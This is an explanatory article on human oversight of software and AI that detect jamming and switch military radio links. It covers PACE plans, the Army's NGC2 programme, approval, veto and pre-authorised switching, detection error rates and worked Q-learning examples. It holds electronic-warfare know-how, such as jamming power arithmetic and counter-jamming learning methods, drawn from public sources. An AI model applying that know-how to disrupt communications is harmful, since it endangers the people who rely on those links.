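# Human oversight of AI that recommends or makes radio and network changes in military operations

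## How military units switch between radio links, and why they want AI to do it

Armed forces in the field depend on radio for orders, reports, shared maps and calls for artillery fire. Radio links fail often, whether because of a hill, a broken cable or enemy interference. To stay in contact, a unit then has to switch, which here means moving to another frequency, band, waveform, route or network. Soldiers have long made switches by hand, working down a list that their unit wrote before the operation. The US Army and Air Force have been funding software that would detect the failure and either recommend a switch or make one. Human oversight of that software means that a person has the authority to approve, stop or undo a switch, and enough time and information to do so. Most of the published detail comes from US programmes, so the people and manuals below are American.

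### Frequencies, waveforms and jamming

A radio wave's frequency is the number of times it oscillates per second. One megahertz (MHz) is a million oscillations per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. A band is a range of neighbouring frequencies that behave in roughly the same way. High frequency, or HF (3 to 30 MHz), can bounce off the upper atmosphere and reach hundreds of kilometres, but it carries little data. Ordinary vehicle voice radios use very high frequency, or VHF (30 to 300 MHz). S-band (2 to 4 GHz) and C-band (4 to 8 GHz) can carry data networks with live maps and video, but over shorter distances, and trees and hills obstruct them more.

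A waveform is the way a radio shapes its signal. Two radios on the same frequency still can't talk unless they use the same waveform. Many military radios are now software-defined, so a soldier can load a new waveform into an existing radio. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.53* (2020), a handbook on tactical radios, makes the signal officer responsible for planning the network and preparing it for use. This is the staff officer who runs a unit's communications (the S-6, in a battalion or brigade). Battalion signal officers still do many of these tasks by hand.

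Jamming is deliberate transmission that drowns out a radio link. According to the U.S. Army manual *Signal Support to Operations* (2019), an enemy needs only a transmitter on the right frequency with enough power. The power needed depends on distance, because the jamming signal competes with the friendly signal at the receiver. In open space a signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so a 500-watt jammer 20 kilometres away reaches a receiver about as strongly as a friendly 5-watt radio 2 kilometres away. Signals fade faster near the ground, which favours the closer transmitter. Jamming can therefore affect radios in the same unit differently. A soldier on a forward slope may hear nothing while the command post, behind a ridge, can still hear everyone.

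The enemy can put all its jamming power on one channel, which the Army calls spot jamming, or spread it over several, which it calls barrage jamming. Spreading the power weakens the jamming on each channel. For example, 500 watts split evenly across ten channels leaves 50 watts for each.

Soldiers do not always recognise jamming. Some jamming makes no sound in the receiver and the set looks normal, so when friendly messages stop arriving, users often assume that their radio is broken. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, describes soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division at an exercise in spring 2026 who had to work out quickly whether an outage came from a cable, a hardware fault or an attack. The Army's first advice to soldiers who are being jammed is to keep operating, because a jammer usually pauses to listen for signs of success. Soldiers can also move the antenna or raise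 their transmitting power, though more power means stronger emissions (the radio energy a unit gives off), which an enemy can use to find the unit. If none of this works, they change frequency or turn to the backup plan.

### The PACE plan and the trouble with moving everyone

That backup plan is called PACE, and it lists in order a unit's primary, alternate, contingency and emergency ways to communicate. *Picking up the PACE* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes a typical plan that starts with secure FM voice radio, then moves to satellite calls, HF radio, and finally an infrared strobe light or a runner with a message.

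Army doctrine sets several requirements for such a list. The unit must have enough working equipment for every step, setting up a backup must not hold up the operation, and the backup must carry as much as the commander requires. The plan should also state triggers, the conditions under which soldiers move down a step. No step should rely on a method the enemy has already denied, but this rule is easy to break. In the manual's own sample plan, artillery units fall back from VHF voice to VHF data, which is little help if the enemy is jamming VHF.

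Each step down also reduces capacity, so even a switch that works perfectly can leave a commander with much less information. The Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card (MDS2)* (2025) sets out a sample plan for a division and its brigades. On the primary, headquarters share a map, orders, graphics and small files through chat rooms. On the alternate, a satellite link that transmits in bursts of 30 to 60 seconds, they can send metadata but no free text.

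The harder problem is getting everybody to move. Michael Brownfield, who in 2020 headed the future capabilities office at the Army's C5ISR Center, its research centre for communications and sensors, described it in SIGNAL Media's *Army Eyes Artificial Intelligence for PACE Planning* (2020). When the signal officer decides to go to the alternate, the people who need to hear about the switch are on the primary, which has failed. Soldiers who caught the last message or recognise the trigger change over. Each of the others now has a stranded radio, one that missed a switch and is still on the old setting, unable to reach anyone who moved. Brownfield said the officer can get everybody onto the alternate over time, but they all have to come back once the primary recovers, since the alternate does less than the mission needs. The return is easier because the alternate still works and can carry the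 order, though a soldier who misses that order is also stranded.

The enemy may be listening while a unit changes frequency. The Army warns that a clumsy change can reveal the new frequency to the jammer, and advises leaving dummy stations on the old one to hide the move. This takes planning, and soldiers must know exactly when to switch.

Manual switching is still possible despite these difficulties. The best recent evidence comes from the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where a resident opposing force uses real jammers against visiting brigades. In Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), officers of that force say they cannot shut down a visiting unit's communications completely. The visitors work through their PACE plans and keep communicating, but messages between headquarters and subordinate units take longer, and the brigade ends up committing its forces piecemeal.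 The officers have watched many brigades do this, but they give only their impressions, without timings.

The same officers have a remedy that doesn't involve automation. Their regiment pushes information over several links all the time, so losing one matters less, and the troop commander at the front decides when to switch without waiting for the signal staff. This seems to work well for them, but it depends on constant practice. One of the officers had averaged eight to ten simulated battles a year for seven years, far more than an ordinary brigade gets.

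### Automated PACE and NGC2

Software looks like a way to get similar speed from soldiers with less practice. In *Path of greatest resilience*, Rivera (2018) of the Army Research Laboratory compared the idea to a mobile phone that joins the home Wi-Fi when its owner walks in. Rivera argued that most soldiers are not network specialists and should not have to master the settings of every radio they carry. Rivera acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because a phone relies on dependable infrastructure and army links are intermittent. Another difference is that a home router is always listening for the phone, whereas a field radio that changes band needs the radio at the other end to change with it.

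By July 2020 the C5ISR Center was trying parts of such a system at an annual field experiment in New Jersey. Press accounts from that summer disagree about how far the work had progressed. C4ISRNET's *US Army begins experimenting with new network tools* (2020) reported that radios under test sensed jamming and changed channel automatically. Brownfield told the outlet that the radios sensed jamming in milliseconds, and that manual switching was "very slow" and "human-driven". SIGNAL Media reported that the Center was testing only some components and had put off the full automated PACE experiment until the technology matured. The SIGNAL Media account is more specific and probably more reliable.

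Brownfield planned to start with simple rules that would make the software look for a better path when a link got worse, and to add AI in later years. In this account, AI would factor in the enemy's behaviour. If S-band were jammed, a simple rule might only switch to another S-band frequency, while AI might leave the band altogether and move to C-band.

Other projects have the same aim. Munoz's *US Army developing prototype A-PACE software* reports that the Army has asked industry for "adaptive PACE" software that would use AI to pick the best option and connect radios that do not share a waveform. ExecutiveBiz's *BBN Technologies Demos Self-Healing Communication Capability* reports that BBN Technologies, funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, has shown a system that kept four scattered sites connected by switching to the next usable waveform when one link was jammed. Announcements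 by buyers and sellers are better evidence of what the services want than of how well the software performs.

The largest programme is now Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's replacement for its battlefield command software and network. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes four layers. The application layer holds the tools that commanders and staff use. Beneath it, the data layer gives those tools a common source of information, with AI services to analyse and share it. The infrastructure layer supplies computing and storage, and the transport layer moves information between users over radios and satellite links. Switching happens in the transport layer, but it affects the layers above because, for example, an artillery request made in the application layer can travel only as fast as the link that carries it.

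In July 2026, after a large desert exercise, the Army declared the system ready to spread to more units, according to DVIDS's *Army leaders* (2026). By September, the III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving the transport and infrastructure layers, including tools that automatically manage network traffic, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026). The article does not say whether a soldier must approve before those tools move traffic. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule for doing so. In October, funding for the coming year was still waiting on Congress, according to Ceder's *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026). Many units will therefore be running PACE plans by hand for years.

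Lt. Gen. Matthew McFarlane, who leads I Corps and is one of the commanders next in line for NGC2, thinks that is a serious weakness. He told a conference in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead", and that a sequential plan built on manual steps is "useless against concurrent multi-band jamming". Such a plan assumes that links fail one at a time and that the next one still works. If the enemy jams VHF, S-band and the satellite link together, each step takes time and moves the unit to another jammed link. McFarlane also objected that every emission gives away a position. Army officers told DefenseScoop much the same that month, and put the time from detection to targeting at minutes.

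McFarlane wants a mesh that breaks up messages, encrypts the pieces and sends them over several kinds of link at once, without waiting for anyone to notice a failure. Calling the existing list of links "useless" looks too strong, given reports from the Mojave that units under real jamming kept talking by going down the list. However, the opposing force there has fewer resources than a major army would, and McFarlane's claim concerns an enemy who can cover several bands together. Using more links at once can also mean more emissions. Part of the proposed solution is to use low power and hide military traffic inside commercial networks.

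Under a PACE plan, a unit switches links at distinct moments, so a person can be asked about each switch. The mesh has no such moments because it constantly reroutes pieces of every message, so a person would have to oversee it through limits set in advance.

### Approval, veto and pre-authorised action

Most proposals give software one of three levels of authority over a switch between radio links, which differ in what happens when nobody responds.

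- **Approval:** the software recommends a switch, and nothing changes until a person agrees. Silence means no. People often call this having a human in the loop.
- **Veto:** the software announces a switch, waits for a set delay, say ten seconds, and goes ahead unless a person stops it. Silence means yes. This is a common meaning of human on the loop.
- **Pre-authorised action:** the software may switch at once, within limits that a person set beforehand. Nobody is consulted at the time.

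Brownfield's 2020 design uses pre-authorised action. The signal officer enters the radio types and frequencies for each step of the PACE plan, and the network picks among them. Armies already give soldiers the same kind of permission when they write triggers into a PACE plan. One system can also combine the three approaches, for instance by making small frequency changes on its own but needing approval to leave a band.

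Phrases such as "on the loop" are much less reliable than the definitions. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Col. John Ohlund of the US Air Force, who directs a team working on air battle management, uses "on the loop" for an arrangement in which a computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a human will "just make some final decisions". If the computer cannot act until the human decides, this is approval, however little the human contributes to the preparation. Others use the same phrase for a machine that acts unless someone objects.

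The phrase "in the loop" can be just as vague. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all work by its AI agents had a human in the loop for now, and that the agents' teams check in with human teams daily. A daily check sounds more like review after the fact than approval of each action, though the command may well do both. Anyone who finds either phrase in a requirement or contract should ask what the software does if the human does nothing.

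### An example unit

A hypothetical unit with 40 radios can illustrate the arithmetic of switching. All 40 are on one S-band data network that carries the unit's shared map, messages and calls for fire. The alternate is a C-band network with the same functions and somewhat less range. The contingency is HF, which can carry voice and short texts over long distances but not a live map, and the emergency method is a runner. Each radio can work in S-band or C-band but not both at once.

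The unit's only signal officer is also its operator, the person who supervises the switching software, and has plenty of other work. If jamming forces the unit onto C-band and only 37 of its 40 radios switch, the officer has to find out which three are cut off.

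## How an automated switch is decided and carried out

An automated switch has seven steps. The software senses the state of the link, detects a fault, identifies the cause, chooses a new setting, sends it to every radio, switches the radios to it, and confirms that they can communicate again. A signal officer working through a PACE plan does much the same, though an experienced officer may combine several steps. Separating the steps matters for oversight because errors look different at each one, and a person needs different information to catch them. Suppose the example unit's S-band network starts losing messages.

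### Sensing, detecting and naming the cause

Software can judge a link by tracking the unit's own traffic, for example by counting lost packets (the small blocks into which a network divides data). It can also use a receiver to measure the energy in the channel. *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures energy. A small robot drove around a one-metre square under Wi-Fi control while a transmitter jammed its channel for five seconds. Software reduced each reading from a cheap receiver on the robot to five numbers, including the average power, the peak power and how much of the channel was in use. A classifier trained on recordings with and without jamming then used these numbers to estimate the probability of jamming.

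Readings can mislead if they come from the wrong place, such as a command post that a ridge shelters from the jammer. They can also arrive late or not at all. In its laboratory tests, *JamShield* (Panitsas, Yigit and colleagues, 2025) assumed that jamming did not affect the software that gathered measurements and forwarded them to a server. A field unit may have to send its measurements over the link that is failing, so the worst-affected radios could be the first to disappear from the operator's screen. A useful display would show which radio each reading came from and how old it is.

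Next, the software has to distinguish a fault from a passing fluctuation. The JamShield detector took a reading every half second. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the clean readings as jamming and missed 9.7% of the jammed ones. With no jamming, that error rate produces four or five false alarms a minute. Designers therefore wait for several bad readings in a row, and Barajas and colleagues required three. If errors were independent, requiring three would cut JamShield's false alarms to about one every two hours. They probably aren't, because a noisy generator that spoils one reading is likely to spoil the next.

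Waiting also makes short bursts easier to miss. For a burst that lasts three readings, JamShield would almost certainly flag at least one, but the chance of flagging all three is about 74%. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a 5G network, where a longer observation window gives fewer false alarms but catches less short-term jamming. It also reports that weak jamming is hard to detect but does hardly any harm. Jamming that turns on and off is also hard to detect, and is a worse problem. An operator could reasonably ask to see how many bad readings the software needs before it acts, and how many it has so far.

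Messages go missing for several reasons, and the remedies differ. A combination of readings often narrows the list.

| Cause | Friendly signal at the receiver | Other energy in the channel | Who loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Unchanged | High | Radios most exposed to the jammer |
| Hill or distance | Weak | Normal | Radios behind the hill or far away |
| Broken radio or cable | Absent | Normal | One radio, or everything connected through the cable |
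| Too much traffic | Unchanged | High, from friendly radios | Everyone, at busy times |

In the field, a friendly transmitter on the wrong frequency produces the same readings as an enemy jammer, and only someone with the friendly frequency plan can tell them apart. JamShield classifies readings as attack or no attack and does not try to identify other causes. Panitsas and colleagues ran their experiments late at night to reduce interference from nearby networks, so the 3.9% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on a crowded battlefield. If software mistakes signal loss behind a hill for jamming, it may move the unit to C-band, where the hill blocks the signal at least as much. An operator with a map might catch that mistake by noticing that all the silent radios are in one valley.

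Sometimes the right remedy is to slow the link down rather than switch frequency. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which pulses of jamming hit a 5G link for nearly four minutes. The network's standard controller is supposed to send data more slowly and robustly when a link gets worse, but it kept the speed near its maximum for most of that time, and many blocks of data failed. This was possibly because it treated the gaps between pulses as good conditions. When a separate jamming detector could force the speed down, the error rate dropped substantially without a change of frequency. The detector's output was a flag of 0 or 1, which an operator could follow easily, although it doesn't show why the value changed.

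### Choosing by a threshold rule

The simplest way for the software to choose a response to a fault is a threshold rule. According to SIGNAL Media, Brownfield planned to start with rules based on bit errors and missing packets. For the example unit, a full rule might be to move to the next frequency on the list if more than 20% of packets go missing for three seconds.

The operator can read this rule, predict what it will do and change it. Most of its faults come from badly chosen numbers. If the rule also returns the unit to the old frequency as soon as losses there fall below 20%, and losses hover around that figure, 40 radios will switch back and forth. Engineers usually prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning than for leaving, such as losses under 5% for a full minute.

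Fixed thresholds also have to be set for each place. Barajas and colleagues needed different power thresholds for the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz Wi-Fi bands because the background differed, and their fixed-threshold design still triggered falsely. Replacing the thresholds with the trained classifier, without changing the switching method, cut the average recovery time by more than half.

In Brownfield's example, a unit jammed in S-band should move to C-band. The rule above would instead move it to another S-band frequency, because the rule uses only the losses on the current channel. Those losses are the same whether the enemy is jamming that one channel (spot jamming) or the whole band (barrage jamming). Under spot jamming, the next S-band frequency will work and may be the better choice, since the unit keeps its range. If the whole band is jammed, the move achieves nothing and the unit has to switch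 again.

In an invented example, the second S-band channel normally delivers 95% of messages, the C-band channel delivers 85%, and jamming stops everything. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy is jamming C-band, the unit can expect that channel to deliver about 77% of its messages (90% of 85%). If there is a 60% chance that the jamming extends across S-band, the unit can expect the second S-band channel to deliver only 38% (40% of 95%). C-band is the better choice whenever the chance of jamming across S-band exceeds about one in five, but a list that ranks channels by their normal quality will still put S-band first.

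To make this calculation, the software needs readings from the rest of S-band and from C-band, an estimate of the jammer's power and position, and some idea of what this enemy has done before. It also needs to know which radios can use C-band and how far apart they are. Brownfield expected AI to supply this wider view, but much of the benefit comes from the extra information, and a person could write a rule that uses it, such as "if energy is high on three or more S-band channels, go to C-band". The case for AI is stronger when there are too many combinations of conditions for anyone to write down in advance.

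### Choosing by trial and error: Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which software tries actions, receives a score for each one, and gradually favours those that score well. Q-learning is one of the simplest. It keeps a table with an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each situation. After every action it adjusts one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

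Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Both are between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the gap between what happened and what the table predicted.

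A small version for the example unit has two situations, "the last message arrived" and "the last message failed". The possible actions are to use one of two S-band channels, S1 and S2, or one C-band channel. A message that arrives on C-band earns 8 points and a failed message earns nothing. Both α and γ are 0.5. Past experience has favoured S-band, but the enemy is now jamming all of it. The table shows the estimates for the situation "the last message failed".

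| What happens | S1 | S2 | C-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| The software uses S2, and the message fails | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| It uses S2 again, and the message fails | 4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| It tries C-band at random, and the message arrives | 4 | 3.4 | 6.5 |

The first update is 6 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 6 − 6) = 4.5. For the last update, assume that the best estimate for "the last message arrived" is 8. The C-band entry then becomes 1 + 0.5 × (8 + 0.5 × 8 − 1) = 6.5. The next time a message fails, the software will switch straight to C-band.

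The random attempt in the last row is called exploration. Without it, the software would always choose the channel with the highest estimate, switching back and forth between S1 and S2 until both estimates fell below 1, which takes 12 failed messages. If it picks at random 30% of the time, each attempt has a one in ten chance of using C-band, and there is about an even chance that it will have found C-band by the seventh attempt. But the software keeps exploring after the jamming stops, and then sends about one message in five over one of the two poorer channels.

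For a single pair of radios, a bad exploratory attempt loses one message. For the example unit, trying C-band means moving all 40 radios, and each move risks leaving some of them stranded. Military users would therefore want most of the exploration done in simulation, or on spare radios, before the software controls a live network. The software's performance then depends on how closely the simulation matched the enemy.

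The table also doesn't record that S1 and S2 are in the same band, which matters in Brownfield's example. Failures on one don't lower the estimate for the other, so the software has to learn about each channel separately. An operator looking at the table would see that C-band now scores 6.5, but nothing about a barrage jammer. In larger problems the table becomes impractical. Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks*, point out that Q-learning is slow when there are many situations and sometimes never settles. Like many researchers, they replace the table with a neural network, which an operator can't read at all. Their software also explores less blindly, by tracking how often it has tried each action and how much jamming it met.

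### What the learning experiments assumed and found

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning against a reactive jammer, which transmits only when it detects a signal. They worked entirely in simulation, with funding from a US Army small-business contract. One transmitter sent to one receiver, and the only condition tracked in the Q-learning table was whether the last transmission was jammed. In the fullest version, the software chose a channel, a power level and a modulation (how densely the radio packs data into its signal).

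The simulated jammer attacks one of two channels at a time, choosing between them with fixed odds. After a successful attack it stays on the same channel 80% of the time, and after a failed one it switches 80% of the time. It also adjusts how faint a signal it will respond to. Its power is 100 times the transmitter's maximum, so the transmitter cannot overpower it.

The software trained for 20,000 runs of 200 time steps each. Its choices were entirely random at first, and the random share fell to 1% over roughly the first 4,600 runs. With two channels and no noise in the jammer's sensing, it earned a total reward of about 43,700, against 22,200 for a radio that kept its power fixed and changed channel on a schedule. With one channel and only power to adjust, it earned 36,600 against 430. The software had learned to keep its power just low enough that the jammer did not respond, while the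 comparison radio always transmitted at full power.

The gains are large, but neither comparison radio reacted to jamming, so the experiment does not show that Q-learning beats a rule that changes channel after a failure. The jammer's way of choosing was also fixed. The simulation did change the signal strength between transmitter and jammer partway through, and the software recovered after a short drop. The team also tested a neural network that received only the total power at the receiver, without a clear indication that jamming had occurred. Its reward with two channels was about 10% lower, which is a fair measure of how much the detection step contributes in this model.

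Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, raised two practical objections to earlier work: changing frequency takes longer than changing power, and sensors make errors. In their simulation, again of one transmitter and one receiver, the software could change frequency every 3 milliseconds and change power and modulation every millisecond. It had five channels and faced three jammers. One jammer attacked whenever it had just detected a strong enough signal, and the other two swept across the channels in a repeating pattern. Letting power and modulation change more often than frequency nearly doubled the data delivered, compared with changing all three together.

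Zhao and colleagues then added random errors to the software's estimates of jamming power. As a benchmark, they used the choices that an unprotected neural network made with perfect sensing. With errors of up to 20 watts for each jammer, the same network made the benchmark choice only 42.2% of the time. They had also trained two networks to tolerate errors of up to 10 watts. The steadier of these matched the benchmark about 83% of the time throughout that range, and it gave up only 2.4% of the data delivered under perfect sensing. Differing from the benchmark was not always harmful, as the errors occasionally improved the result. The errors were also random, whereas an enemy might create misleading readings on purpose. Sensor errors are hard for an operator to notice because the recommendation will look sensible next to the readings on the screen, which are wrong in the same way.

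Other recent tests have given mixed results on whether learning beats simple rules. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), groups of simulated radios that learned together did better against a reactive jammer than radios using a stay-or-switch rule. But in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026), a simple heuristic for a single radar scored higher than every learning method in every test, on both recorded and simulated signals. This may be because learning helps most when many radios have to avoid each other as well as the jammer. A buyer should still require a test of any learning system against a good rule.

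### Choosing from plans that staff compare

Planning tools are used much earlier and leave the choice to people. In April 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the US military's shared network, released Electromagnetic Battle Management – Joint Decision Support together with US Strategic Command. According to DISA (2025), staffs can use it to analyse how a mission will use the spectrum, create several plans, compare how well they would work, and test them in a virtual war game. Its users are spectrum planners at the headquarters that run operations across whole regions.

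This software helps with automated switching indirectly. Planners can use it to work out beforehand whether S-band or C-band is the better fallback against a particular enemy, and put that ranking into the list that faster software uses. This gives people hours to question the reasoning, but the ranking may be out of date if the enemy has moved its jammers since the staff finished the plan. The software doesn't retune radios itself, and it wouldn't help a signal officer whose network has just failed.

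Some of this planning work is moving towards automation. In AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Components Helping Advance EMS Space*, Bob Marcial, chief spectrum manager at the US military's Pacific headquarters, describes tools that predict interference and others that resolve frequency conflicts without human help. Marcial says that "what we have are a lot of Excel spreadsheets", so the shift is probably at an early stage.

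### Telling every radio, moving and confirming

Once a switch is decided, every radio has to make it. The software can announce the switch on the old channel before that channel fails completely, or send the order over another link, such as HF. Alternatively, all the radios can carry the same list and trigger, so that a radio that receives nothing for 30 seconds switches to C-band without an order. This method works even when the jamming is total, but a radio that loses the signal behind a hill will switch to C-band alone, even if nothing is wrong with the network.

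In many designs, one radio decides for the rest. *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* (2021) notes that the first- and third-placed teams in a large US competition for intelligent radios relied on a leader that the radios elected. This gives good results because the leader can take the whole network into account, but it fails if the enemy jams the leader or the leader moves out of range. The simulation by Zhao and colleagues has a similar dependence, because its software sits at the receiver and must send each decision to the transmitter over a separate low-rate control link.

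Acknowledgements help confirm that radios received the order to switch, but they can't remove all doubt. If 39 radios confirm and one is silent, that radio may have missed the order, or the jamming may have blocked its reply. Asking again doesn't resolve this, because the next reply could be blocked too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. In practice, the software repeats the order several times and sets a time for the switch. A person has to decide, either at the time or through a rule set beforehand, whether 39 confirmations are enough to go ahead.

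The switch itself is fastest when the new link is already running. The best design that Barajas and colleagues tested kept two Wi-Fi connections open, one in each band, so the software only had to redirect traffic from one to the other. Recovery took 0.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds when a single connection had to leave one band and join the other. The router was listening on both bands throughout, so no other device had to be told about the switch. The example unit can't use this design because its radios work in one band at a time. A unit with two radios per vehicle could, though it would give off more emissions.

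The robot confirmed the switch by sending a short test message to the router and waiting for the reply. That is enough for one robot, but with 40 radios, a reply from one shows only that the new channel works for that radio. The operator needs a list of the radios heard since the switch, the ones still missing, and where each was last heard. The software should also check the services that matter, since a link can carry a test message and still be too slow for the map.

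Confirming that it is safe to switch back is harder, because the robot's receiver retuned to the new channel after each switch and stopped measuring the old one. To return to S-band when the jamming ends, a unit must either keep a receiver listening on that band or switch a radio back to test it.

### Software-defined networking

Some switches only reroute data between links that are already working. In a conventional network, each router calculates its own routes by exchanging information with its neighbours, and a technician configures each router separately. Software-defined networking moves routing decisions into one program, the controller, which tracks the state of the whole network and sends each router instructions for forwarding traffic. If the satellite link between two command posts fails, one decision at the controller can make every router involved send calls for fire over C-band,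 move chat messages to HF and hold back video.

Eimers (2025), in *Software-defined networking provides configurable C2 for Army's next generation data needs*, describes software-defined networking as essential to NGC2 because it lets the network adapt in real time and greatly reduces the configuration soldiers must do. The C5ISR Center had tried it in field experiments for several years. In mid-2025, AI control that would anticipate disruptions was still being developed with industry. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force's network strategy also relies on software-defined links between distant sites, so that users need not care whether data travels by fibre, wire or satellite.

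A controller helps oversight by giving the operator one place to see every change, keep a log and stop further changes. It also accepts the same command from a person, a script or an agent built on a language model, so an armed force can change who or what decides without rebuilding the network. Concentrating control in this way also creates risks. A mistaken instruction reaches every router at once. If only some routers receive an update, two of them may pass the same packets back and forth until the packets expire. Jamming can also cut the controller off from its routers, which then typically keep following their last instructions while the controller's information about the network goes out of date.

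BBN's system for the Air Force belongs in the same group because it reroutes traffic over whichever link is best. RTX (2026), BBN's parent company, says the system does this "without operator input", which makes it pre-authorised action. The announcement includes no timings or explanation of how the system decides which link is best.

### The DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge and what followed

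The largest public trial of radios that choose their own frequencies was a competition run from 2016 to 2019 by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Its starting point was inefficient use of spectrum rather than jamming. Governments usually license each band to particular users for years, and much of the spectrum sits idle while other parts are crowded. *Overview of the Colosseum* (2019) describes the aim as allocating spectrum at machine speed, according to current conditions and demand. DARPA built the Colosseum for the contest. It is a large emulator in which real radio hardware exchanges signals through a computed model of terrain and interference.

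In each match, five teams' networks shared the same spectrum. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by one of the competing teams, explains that a team earned points for delivering its own traffic on time but also had to keep the other teams above a minimum level, so no team could win by taking all the spectrum. The networks had a shared channel for reporting which frequencies they were using. In one scenario, squads of soldiers in a city shared 20 MHz, and demand grew from voice to video and large files. Some scenarios included jammers.

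Ten teams reached the October 2019 final of DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, and GatorWings, from the University of Florida, won the $2 million first prize. DARPA (2019) said the event was further proof that autonomous networks can beat "static, human-driven spectrum allocation", meaning licences that stay fixed for years. A signal officer who changes frequency during a battle would be much harder to beat. Neighbouring networks in the contest also reported their frequencies to competitors, which an enemy will not do.

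DARPA's announcement credited the winning team's use of reinforcement learning, but John Shea, who co-led the team, GatorWings, later gave a more complicated account. Shea (2020) writes in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* that the software had to assign 400 combinations of channel and time slot among as many as 100 streams of traffic, which allows 100 to the power of 400 possible schedules. No learning method could handle the whole problem, so the team divided it. One part selected channels, another decided which streams to carry, and a third filled the slots using conventional optimisation. The team had both a learning method and an expert system (rules written by people) for selecting channels. In the last weeks, rival teams changed their strategies so quickly that the learning method couldn't catch up, and GatorWings switched to the expert system.

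That is a useful warning for military switching, because a wartime enemy would also change its behaviour quickly to win. Shea still concluded that a mixed group of autonomous radios can manage spectrum within seconds, and that the scoring rules largely determine how the radios behave. The organisers deliberately took people out of the individual decisions and exercised their control over the result through the scoring rules they wrote.

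*Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) compared jamming on the Colosseum emulator with jamming over the air and found that the Wi-Fi link suffered in much the same way in both, which is some support for testing switching software on the emulator before field trials. Government work on sharing spectrum has concentrated on the narrower problem of letting commercial networks use the band from 3.1 to 3.45 GHz without disturbing the military radars that operate in it. NTIA, which manages the US government's use of spectrum, called for a demonstration in that band that would go beyond the civilian sharing scheme already used in the neighbouring band. By October 2025 the Pentagon had set up the Advanced Spectrum Coexistence Demonstration, in which vendors test their sharing technology (DefenseScoop, 2025). BBN is building a prototype spectrum manager for the programme,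 according to ExecutiveBiz.

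## Working out whether a person has time to step in

Brownfield told SIGNAL Media that automated PACE would relieve signal officers and soldiers of having to "understand and respond at human speed". Some switches have to be automated because they have to happen before anyone could look up from another task. Others can wait for minutes or hours, so a person is quick enough to handle them. To tell them apart, a designer has to estimate how long the mission can do without the link and how much of that time the software uses. The remaining time has to be long enough for a person who may be busy with something else to respond.

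### From single hops to changes of plan

The fastest changes are the single hops of a frequency-hopping radio, which keeps switching frequency so that a jammer can't settle on it. SINCGARS, a VHF voice radio that the US Army has used for decades, hops 111 times a second, according to O'Reilly's *SINCGARS Waveform*, so it spends about 9 milliseconds on each frequency. The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios* reports that India's defence research organisation wants a jammer that can counter radios hopping up to 2,000 times a second. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator study in which drivers took half a second on average just to look away from another task after an alarm. In that time, a radio hopping 2,000 times a second would change frequency 1,000 times.

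Nobody can approve or veto an individual hop, so people control hopping by setting it up beforehand. Soldiers load the keys that determine the pattern. The U.S. Army's *Prepare/Operate SINCGARS Non-ICOM Frequency Hopping (Net Member)*, an older training course, allowed a soldier 30 minutes to get one radio working in a secure hopping net. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people can play while an AI system is running, describes a similar case in cars. Nobody can step in during automatic emergency braking, but a person may be able to adjust the distance at which it triggers. Real-time oversight of hops is impossible, but people can still do the slower kind that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, in which data gathered over days or weeks leads to changes in the system's settings or design.

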